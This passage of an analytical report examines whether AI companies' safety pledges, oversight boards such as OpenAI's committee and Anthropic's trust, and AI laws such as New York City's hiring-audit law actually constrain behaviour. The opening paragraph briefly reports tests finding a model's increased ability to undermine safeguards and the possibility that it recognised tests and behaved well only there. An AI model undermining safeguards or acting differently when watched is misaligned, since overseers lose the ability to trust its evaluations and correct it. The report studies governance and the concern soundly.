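For models with High or Critical capabilities, the framework requires the argument for safeguards to hold up against any discovered ability or tendency of the model to undermine them. OpenAI mainly answered that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break security rules. That is reassuring about Astra's tendencies, but the tests had found an increase in its ability. If Astra recognised some tests as tests, its good behaviour in them would also be weaker evidence of its tendencies. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses on the day of release, so outsiders could question its conclusion but could not block the release.

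OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. In July it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the document, which The Next Web reports it described as streamlining ahead of a possible share listing. A revision made at such a time would normally count heavily against a company, but OpenAI released Astra under the old text and announced the rewrite in advance, so it is still unclear whether the new version will be stronger or weaker. The test will be whether it keeps the duty to halt development at Critical, now that the company knows how much it can lose by complying.

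### Limits that the US government requested

Some restrictions on AI models in 2026 came from the US government rather than from the companies' commitments. In mid-2026 it requested limits on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that accepts such a request restrains itself in some sense, but this is poor evidence that it would do so without being asked.

Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models both voluntarily and after government involvement. It first chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement helped to change the Trump administration's hands-off policy towards AI, according to a New York Times account cited by Gizmodo. In June, Gizmodo reported that government alarm had led to Anthropic models being disabled. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release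 Testing* reports that the company also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review. Only the Mythos Preview limit counts as evidence of voluntary restraint.

To tell whether a commitment changed a company's behaviour or only expressed intent, a reader should find out who proposed the limit, when the company first adopted it, and what the company stood to lose by refusing a government request. The potential loss matters even when the request has no legal force. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, any AI company could reasonably have feared that refusing the government would be expensive.

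The delay to Astra looks voluntary by this standard. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, which suggests the company decided before telling officials. Federal officials were running a voluntary review of new models at the time and had not published its details, so informal pressure remains possible.

In the table, high confidence means that new evidence would probably not reverse the verdict. Moderate confidence means that a few internal documents could.

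| Case | Cost of keeping the commitment | What the company did | Rival explanations | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's superalignment promise | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Dissolved the team after ten months | It might have planned to supply most of it later | Not delivered; moderate to high |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | Defence contracts, one worth up to $10 billion | Gave up contracts in 2018, removed the pledge in 2025 | Staff protests and missing certifications in 2018 | Probably changed conduct, then withdrawn; moderate |
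| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Possible loss of its position against rivals | Removed it before any publicly known trigger | Genuine learning about what a lone pause could achieve | Weakened; high. Mainly because of competition; moderate |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Computing power, engineering and some blocked legitimate questions | Added them, after narrowing the security standard | Fear of scandal or lawsuits | Framework changed the safeguards; moderate |
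| Anthropic's limits on military use | A $200 million contract and possibly billions in revenue | Refused the Pentagon's demand and sued | New users and staff loyalty | Kept; high. Written limits affected the decision; moderate |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Delayed research | Paused, then resumed under tighter controls | Framework, staff pressure, liability | Mainly a response to the breach; moderate |
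| OpenAI's extra controls on Astra and delayed release | About four weeks, extra computing power and friction for users | Restricted work, then released in stages | Breach, publicity, law, political pressure | Framework contributed; moderate |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 | Lost customers | Restricted access after a government review | Anthropic's own caution | Not evidence of voluntary restraint; moderate |

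## Judging ethics boards, trusts and oversight committees

Some companies have created ethics boards, trusts or committees that are supposed to restrain management at moments like the release of Astra, and the companies that joined the White House accord of September 2026 promised board committees on safety. From outside, most of these bodies look much the same. Six questions help to tell which of them can constrain anyone:

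1. What may it block? If it can only advise, it depends on management's willingness to listen.
2. What is it entitled to see? Members cannot object to a plan they have not heard about.
3. Who appoints and removes its members?
4. Who pays for it, and do its members gain when the company does?
5. May it publish its views without the company's permission?
6. What happens when management, staff or investors overrule it?

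### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It picked eight outside experts to advise it on subjects such as face recognition, and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

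Google's products did not need the council's approval, so ending the council did not change what Google built. A company that can appoint all of a body's members can usually abolish the body just as easily. Google's employees had no formal role but turned out to have more influence than the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its AI ethics board more seriously. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The board later spent about a year discussing whether police should test drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial. A few weeks later, in June 2022, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold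 back, and objected publicly when it went ahead. Three days after the announcement Axon paused the project, and the next day nine of the twelve members said they were resigning.

The resignations probably changed less than the objections did. Axon had already announced the pause when the members made their resignations public, though Smith may have known they would resign. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because the drone did not exist yet. The resignations showed the public that most of the board would no longer vouch for Axon. But the members who left could no longer use the threat of resignation, and the company lost most of its internal critics. Axon set up a new advisory council later that year.

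Even the board's success with face recognition did not last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The board may still have delayed the technology by several years, although Axon might have waited anyway because face matching was unreliable in 2019.

Axon's board could publish its disagreement, which is how the public learned that Smith had ignored the board. The board could not block anything, and it had little warning of the school plan.

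### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power that Axon's members lacked. It controlled the whole company, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

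Nobody had to challenge Altman's dismissal in court. The board could remove him, but it could not make employees stay, and OpenAI was worth little without them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat, but its offer to hire everyone made the employees' threat to leave believable.

The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors told the staff almost nothing about their reasons for dismissing him. If they had published their evidence on the first day, some employees might have sided with them.

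Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think such bodies can harm the cause they exist to protect. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded the next year by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell it there, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, because Altman stayed and the company lost the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety.

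The Ben & Jerry's case shows how an owner can move an asset out of an oversight body's reach without changing the body's powers. The comparison with OpenAI is weaker because its directors may not have been trying to do what Fried thinks they failed to do. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. Gioino reports that only three companies have combined a for-profit business with guardians of this kind, which is too few to show that the idea is bad.

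### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. This power is stronger than what most oversight bodies have, because the committee can stop a model's release without dismissing anyone. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee's chair may also attend the corporation's board meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors.

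Fried doubts that much has changed. According to Gioino, Altman selected the current board, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the corporation's board. Directors who approved a commercial plan at the corporation would then have to resist it at the foundation. The foundation also received a stake of about 26 percent in the corporation, so delaying a profitable model would cost the foundation money. Even a conscientious director has a reason to favour the release, because the foundation could spend that money on good causes.

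The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring on conditions that include a focus on safety, so outsiders with legal authority have some say over what happens next. Fried expects OpenAI might ask them to loosen the terms if its structure makes its shares hard to sell.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot stop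 a model's release themselves, but they can elect directors who would stop it and remove directors who should have stopped it but did not.

Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The company's charter seems to give the trust less power than that. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the charter as it stood in early October and finds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would warn the trustees if Anthropic tried to do what Unilever did with its Israeli licence, but they would still need their directors to prevent it.

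The trust's majority has also been less secure than it looks. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. One of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter at that time, chief executive Dario Amodei would normally have broken a tie. The trust therefore held its majority for a few weeks, then went without one for more than four months because it had not filled a seat it had the right to fill.

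The trustees choose their successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped to design the trust. Terms last one year, so a trustee who displeased the others could soon be replaced. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the five trustees the company's board originally chose, including Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other current members, who are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat is vacant. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance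 body rather than an AI safety body. That matters because the trustees have to judge whether their directors understood a risk report, and they will need outside help to do so.

Under their agreement with Anthropic, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and his co-authors add that the company may withhold material to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. These exceptions are sensible, but under the agreement the trust still depends mainly on Anthropic for information and money.

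### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. It called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. The early critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried approves of the provision. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will not go too far, and so are less likely to provoke the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board.

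Fried has a point about stability. But the trust exists partly to resist investors when profit and safety conflict, which is when investors would want to use the failsafe.

The October filing moves much of this power to other people. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Public investors can hold at most 49.9 percent, so they could hardly abolish the trust on their own. Employees will get Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

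This protects the trust from shareholders who want quick profits, but much less from the managers it is supposed to oversee. The managers would need the staff to agree, which may be a serious obstacle at a company where many people joined because of safety, though OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the trust would then be the strongest single force in the company it oversees.

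Because the trust elects most of its directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from needing an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent. Its two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and the trust appears to have appointed both.

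No public dispute has yet shown what the trust would do against determined managers. It does not seem to have objected publicly in February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but its appointees were not yet a majority of the board.

### Giving someone responsibility

An oversight body meets a few times a year, and somebody else has to do the daily work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied which internal arrangements lead to results by examining programmes to increase diversity among managers at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined the workforce data that employers had to report to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each programme.

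Programmes that gave particular people responsibility, such as diversity committees, full-time diversity staff and affirmative action plans, were followed by the broadest gains in diversity among managers. After a workplace created a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19 percent, and the odds for black women and black men rose by 27 and 12 percent. These changes are modest. If white women held 20 percent of management jobs, a 19 percent rise in the odds would take their share to about 23 percent. Mentoring and networking had smaller effects, and diversity training and evaluations of managers had the smallest. Training worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for the results.

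For AI, this suggests checking whether a named person or team is responsible for carrying out a safety framework, and what happens if they fail. By that standard, OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to dissolve the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework was a bad sign, unless it gave the same duties to someone else.

The analogy is limited. Managers are easy to count, but there is no comparable measure of how safe a model is. Diversity staff rarely had to stop a product worth billions, and American employers faced lawsuits and government reviews if their figures looked bad. The researchers allowed for fixed differences between workplaces, but an employer may have created a committee just when it became more serious about change. The study is better evidence that responsibility helps achieve a goal management has accepted than that it stops management from doing something it wants to do.

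### Whether staff can object safely

Employees often know about a problem before any trustee does, so a body's right to information is worth much less if employees are afraid to approach it. Suppose five employees know that their company has skipped a promised test, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 67 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 23 percent. This greatly lowers p in the cost-of-breach condition, even though the text of the commitment is the same.

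OpenAI has been accused of creating this sort of fear before. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

A more difficult case arose in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave few further details.

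The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

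Both accounts could be partly right. Somebody can disclose too much while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The messages that would help settle the matter are confidential. Without them, neither the dismissals nor OpenAI's statement is enough for outsiders to conclude whether the company retaliated.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. The researchers wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If staff cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less. California's new whistleblower protections probably would not help much, because METR is a private organisation, not the attorney general.

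Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They made this appeal publicly, after losing their jobs. A company could protect staff better and earlier by writing down what they may tell an evaluator, letting them take concerns to the oversight body without going through management, and requiring that body's consent before dismissing anyone for contact with an evaluator. The body could then review the confidential evidence and publish its conclusion. METR secured a limited right of this kind in its reviews of Anthropic, where it could at least disclose that redactions had occurred.

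### Rating two current bodies

The ratings below describe each body's formal position in late 2026, except that a right to information counts for less if employees may be afraid to use it.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What may it block? | Strong. It can veto decisions that affect safety. | Moderate. It chooses most directors but cannot stop a release itself. |
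| What may it see? | Moderate. Its chair can follow the corporation's board, but the dismissals may discourage staff from speaking. | Moderate. It can request information, with exceptions. |
| Who appoints and removes members? | Weak. The foundation's directors are nearly all directors of the corporation too. | Fairly strong. Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. |
| Who pays? | Weak. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. | Moderate. Trustees have no stake but rely on Anthropic for resources. |
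| May it publish? | Weak. It has no publicly known right to publish over the company's objection. | Weak to moderate. It has no such known right either, but can request outside reviews of risk reports. |
| What if others overrule it? | Moderate. State attorneys general can insist on the agreed terms, or agree to relax them. | Weak. Founders and employees can overrule it together, and only the company and large stockholders can enforce the trust. |

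OpenAI's committee is better able to stop a particular model quickly, provided its members are willing to oppose their fellow directors. Anthropic's trustees are freer to disagree with management, but they would have to act slowly, by changing the board. The most useful new evidence about either body would be a release that it delayed against the chief executive's wishes, and no such case is publicly known.

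## Laws that exist mainly on paper

An AI law may not change behaviour any more than a pledge does, even though it applies to companies that would never set up a trust or a safety committee, and officials can punish those that ignore it. Legislatures have sometimes passed laws that few people followed and nobody enforced, and most of those involved in passing them seemed satisfied.

### Why legislators pass laws that change little

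Symbolic legislation is law that satisfies people by being passed, whether or not it changes the conduct it regulates. The political scientist Murray Edelman described one kind in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Millions of people may worry about monopolies or high electricity prices, but few follow what a regulator does from month to month. The regulated companies follow it closely, because each decision affects their profits. A strict-sounding statute reassures the public, which then loses interest, while the companies negotiate the details with the agency.

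Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) gives a different explanation, based on the American temperance movement, which won a national ban on making and selling alcohol that lasted from 1920 to 1933. Gusfield argued that many supporters were native-born, rural Protestants who felt they were losing status to city dwellers and Catholic immigrants. The ban gave their way of life constitutional recognition, which they could value even where people kept drinking.

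A law passed for symbolic reasons can still change behaviour. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent. But the two theories suggest that a politician's satisfaction with a new AI law is poor evidence of its effect, because she may be pleased with the reassurance or recognition it provides.

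### Norway's housemaid law

*Some Social Functions of Legislation* (1966), by the Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, describes the classic case of a law that satisfied both its supporters and its opponents. In 1948 Norway's parliament passed a law that limited housemaids' working hours, guaranteed them time off and required extra pay for overtime. These were substantial rights for women who often lived in their employers' homes and could be called on at almost any hour.

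About two years later, researchers interviewed housewives and maids in Oslo. Breaches were common, and many in both groups knew little about the rules. Those who knew the rules did not seem to follow them more closely. Where a maid's conditions did match the law, custom and the shortage of maids, which made it easy for a dissatisfied maid to change jobs, were more likely causes than the law itself.

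The enforcement provisions help explain this. The penalty clause was narrow, and a maid's employer could be prosecuted only if she asked for it, which meant accusing the person she lived with. No inspector had a routine reason to visit private homes. The text was also hard for anyone but a lawyer to understand. The penalty seems to have gone unused in those first years.

Aubert found the reason in the parliamentary debates. Some speakers presented the law as a major reform for an exploited group, while others argued that it mostly wrote down what decent households already did and so needed no forceful penalties. The generous rights pleased the reformers, and the weak enforcement reassured the people who would otherwise have resisted those rights. Parliament never had to settle which side was right, because the law included no way to find out.

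Without an earlier survey or a comparison group, the interviews cannot rule out a small or slow effect. For example, a maid who never went to court might still have mentioned the law when she negotiated her hours.

### How visible structures come to count as compliance

A law can also produce a lot of activity without achieving its aim. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her argument in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, organisations therefore had to decide for themselves what the term meant and how to measure compliance. Edelman added that the law constrained procedures more than results and that enforcement was weak.

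Her later work, including *Working Law* (2016), follows the process all the way to the courts:

1. Legislators pass a broad rule and leave its meaning unclear.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers warn employers about the legal risk and recommend something visible, such as an anti-discrimination policy, an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure.
3. Employers copy one another until every respectable organisation has these structures.
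4. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers present the structures as evidence of fair treatment.
5. Judges, who cannot observe an employer's motives directly, begin to accept that evidence, sometimes without asking whether the structures work.
6. Lawyers and managers hear about the rulings and recommend the same structures to more employers.

Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. In ordinary decoupling, a court could still punish the gap between policy and practice, but here it may accept the policy as sufficient for compliance.

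The Supreme Court moved in this direction in 1998, when it ruled in two cases that an employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's sexual harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. The defence is not available if the harassment led to a dismissal, demotion or similar action. Even so, an employee who distrusts her company's procedure must weigh the risk that a court will blame her for not using it.

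The main statistical evidence comes from *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four co-authors. They read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and recorded when judges inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of a structure. This deference increased over time and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

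The study does not show how many of these employers had discriminated, so some deferential judges may have reached the right result. Most disputes also settle without a written opinion. And such structures can have some effect, since Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that management became somewhat more diverse after workplaces created diversity committees. Judges should therefore ask for evidence that a structure works. *Laurie Edelman Scholarship and Mentorship in Action*, a tribute to her, includes a similar warning against inferring compliance from "ineffective symbolic structures".

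AI companies already have safety frameworks, risk officers and review boards that they can present as evidence of compliance. Laws such as California's SB 53 let each company write its own framework, which gives courts an even stronger reason to rely on these structures when deciding what compliance means.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

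The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with it by publishing a very low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how the law worked from a job seeker's position. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City.

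These numbers do not prove that any employer broke the law, even if they look like mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

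An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is true, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If the law covered only 14 of the 267 employers, the 14 reports could represent perfect compliance. If it covered 200, compliance would be 7 percent. Anyone checking the White House pledges at least knew which companies had made them.

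Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company said that, to comply, it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, but a count of audit reports would not show the change.

The published audits are also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short of that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. At least 116 audits had been published by early November 2024, but the additional audits don't make the sample more representative if employers mostly withhold bad results.

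### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.

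The department relied mainly on complaints. Its head at the time told the city council that it had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since few applicants would know that software had rejected them.

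Mayuga also said that the previous administration had given the department no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise in AI and discrimination. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department had also not consulted the city's technology office about potential violations. More money would have helped, but the budget alone does not explain why the department did not consult that office.

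The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. A new mayor then appointed Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the FTC, to lead the department. amNewYork's *Employer risk alert* says a proposed budget would have doubled the department's funds, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its funding and staff have grown. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

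The legal text has changed less. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144, the hiring law. As of early December 2026, no public penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have followed the Comptroller's audit. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, so lawyers at least are taking the threat of enforcement more seriously. But the department also has new campaigns on pricing and subscriptions to attend to.

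### When the government has to regulate itself

The federal government had similar trouble getting its own agencies to follow AI rules. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined 45 requirements from two executive orders, issued in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public information, they could confirm that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent, though agencies may have met others without publishing evidence. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published a required inventory of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

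The record has improved since then. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and gave them more detailed reporting instructions. The combined inventory for that year listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. Some of the increase must reflect greater use of AI rather than better reporting. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025 but kept both the inventories and the chief AI officers in its guidance that April.

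Those agencies had a legal duty from the start. The improvement came after each had a named official responsible for the work and a central office asking for the results, which is some evidence that these arrangements helped.

### Four warning signs

A reader can look for signs of a paper law before it has any record.

**No complainant with standing.** Standing is the right to bring a case, which courts usually limit to people harmed by the breach. Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to sue. The federal orders on AI expressly create no rights that outsiders can enforce in court. A right to complain also does little to help someone who doesn't know about the breach or who, like the housemaid, depends on the person she would accuse. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* describes state bills that would let applicants sue employers, developers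 and vendors.

**Discretion over coverage.** A law is most likely to exist mainly on paper when a company can escape it by describing its own decisions differently. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. A threshold based on revenue or computing power is cruder but easier for outsiders to check.

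**The law may provide no budget for enforcement.** The statute may not mention money, so the reader has to find out whether the enforcer received new staff and whether any of them understand the subject. Mayuga testified almost two years after enforcement began, but the gap she described existed when the law passed.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a maximum penalty of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. An employer that broke the law every day for a year could owe roughly $547,000. That may be enough to deter an employer that would save only the price of an audit by breaking the law.

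Some employers could save much more by not complying. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and shows a ratio of 0.7, and that publishing it would add a 5 percent chance of a discrimination case costing $2 million. The expected cost of complying is $20,000 plus $100,000, or $120,000. The full year's fine deters the employer only if the chance of paying it is above about 22 percent. If the city penalised only 30 days of use, the fine would be $44,000, and the employer would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught.

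Discretion over coverage is probably the worst of the four defects, because it hides the evidence that might persuade a legislature to fix the other three. But researchers often study laws that already look weak, so these examples cannot show how many successful laws began with the same defects.

### Can a weak law be strengthened later?

Supporters of a weak law often argue that it is a first step, and sometimes they are right. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which at first could investigate complaints and seek settlements but could not sue employers. In 1972 Congress gave it the power to sue private employers and extended the law to smaller firms. If the Act's supporters had insisted on a strong commission from the start, they might have lost the whole bill.

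A weak law can also build skills and habits. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 may do the most good by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. The law has created work for auditors too, and a later, stricter law would need experienced auditors.

Murray Edelman's theory, however, implies that a law that reassures the public reduces the pressure to improve it. Companies also invest in the easiest interpretation of a law, which gives them a reason to defend that interpretation. Delay can also make an improvement less useful. Norway replaced its 1948 housemaid law in 1963, when far fewer households employed live-in maids. AI products change much faster than domestic service did, so delay could matter more for AI laws.

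Unlike many weak laws, the Civil Rights Act let individual workers sue from the beginning. Their cases produced evidence and kept the subject in public view while the commission was weak. A weak AI law is more likely to improve if it gives somebody outside the company the means to discover breaches and a reason to pursue them. Mandatory reports to a public register and a scheduled review by an independent auditor would help. Without such features, the claim that the law can be strengthened later is a prediction about what politicians will do, and a reader should judge the law by its current powers and budget.

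In New York City, the department may soon start to fine employers. If it does, and many of the 267 then publish audits of tools they were already using in 2023, the law probably covered far more than 14 of them all along.

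## How summit declarations and other unenforced statements can still change behaviour

Nobody can fine a government for ignoring a summit declaration, whereas New York City can at least start to fine employers. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 has no penalties, no inspectors and hardly any duties specific enough to break. Under the cost-of-breach condition, such a statement should change nothing, because S is zero and R is small.

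But those values can change after the signing. A public statement can change what companies expect of each other or what their staff consider normal. It can give critics words to quote, set up an organisation, or supply text for a later law.

### Coordinating expectations

Legal scholars call a law expressive when its message influences behaviour independently of its sanctions. Such a law is nearly the opposite of an expressive commitment, which does not change its maker's conduct.

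In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) imagines drivers in a country with no custom about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "Drive on the right", most people will do so even without a penalty, because each expects the others to. The announcement creates a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it. Schelling developed the idea by asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

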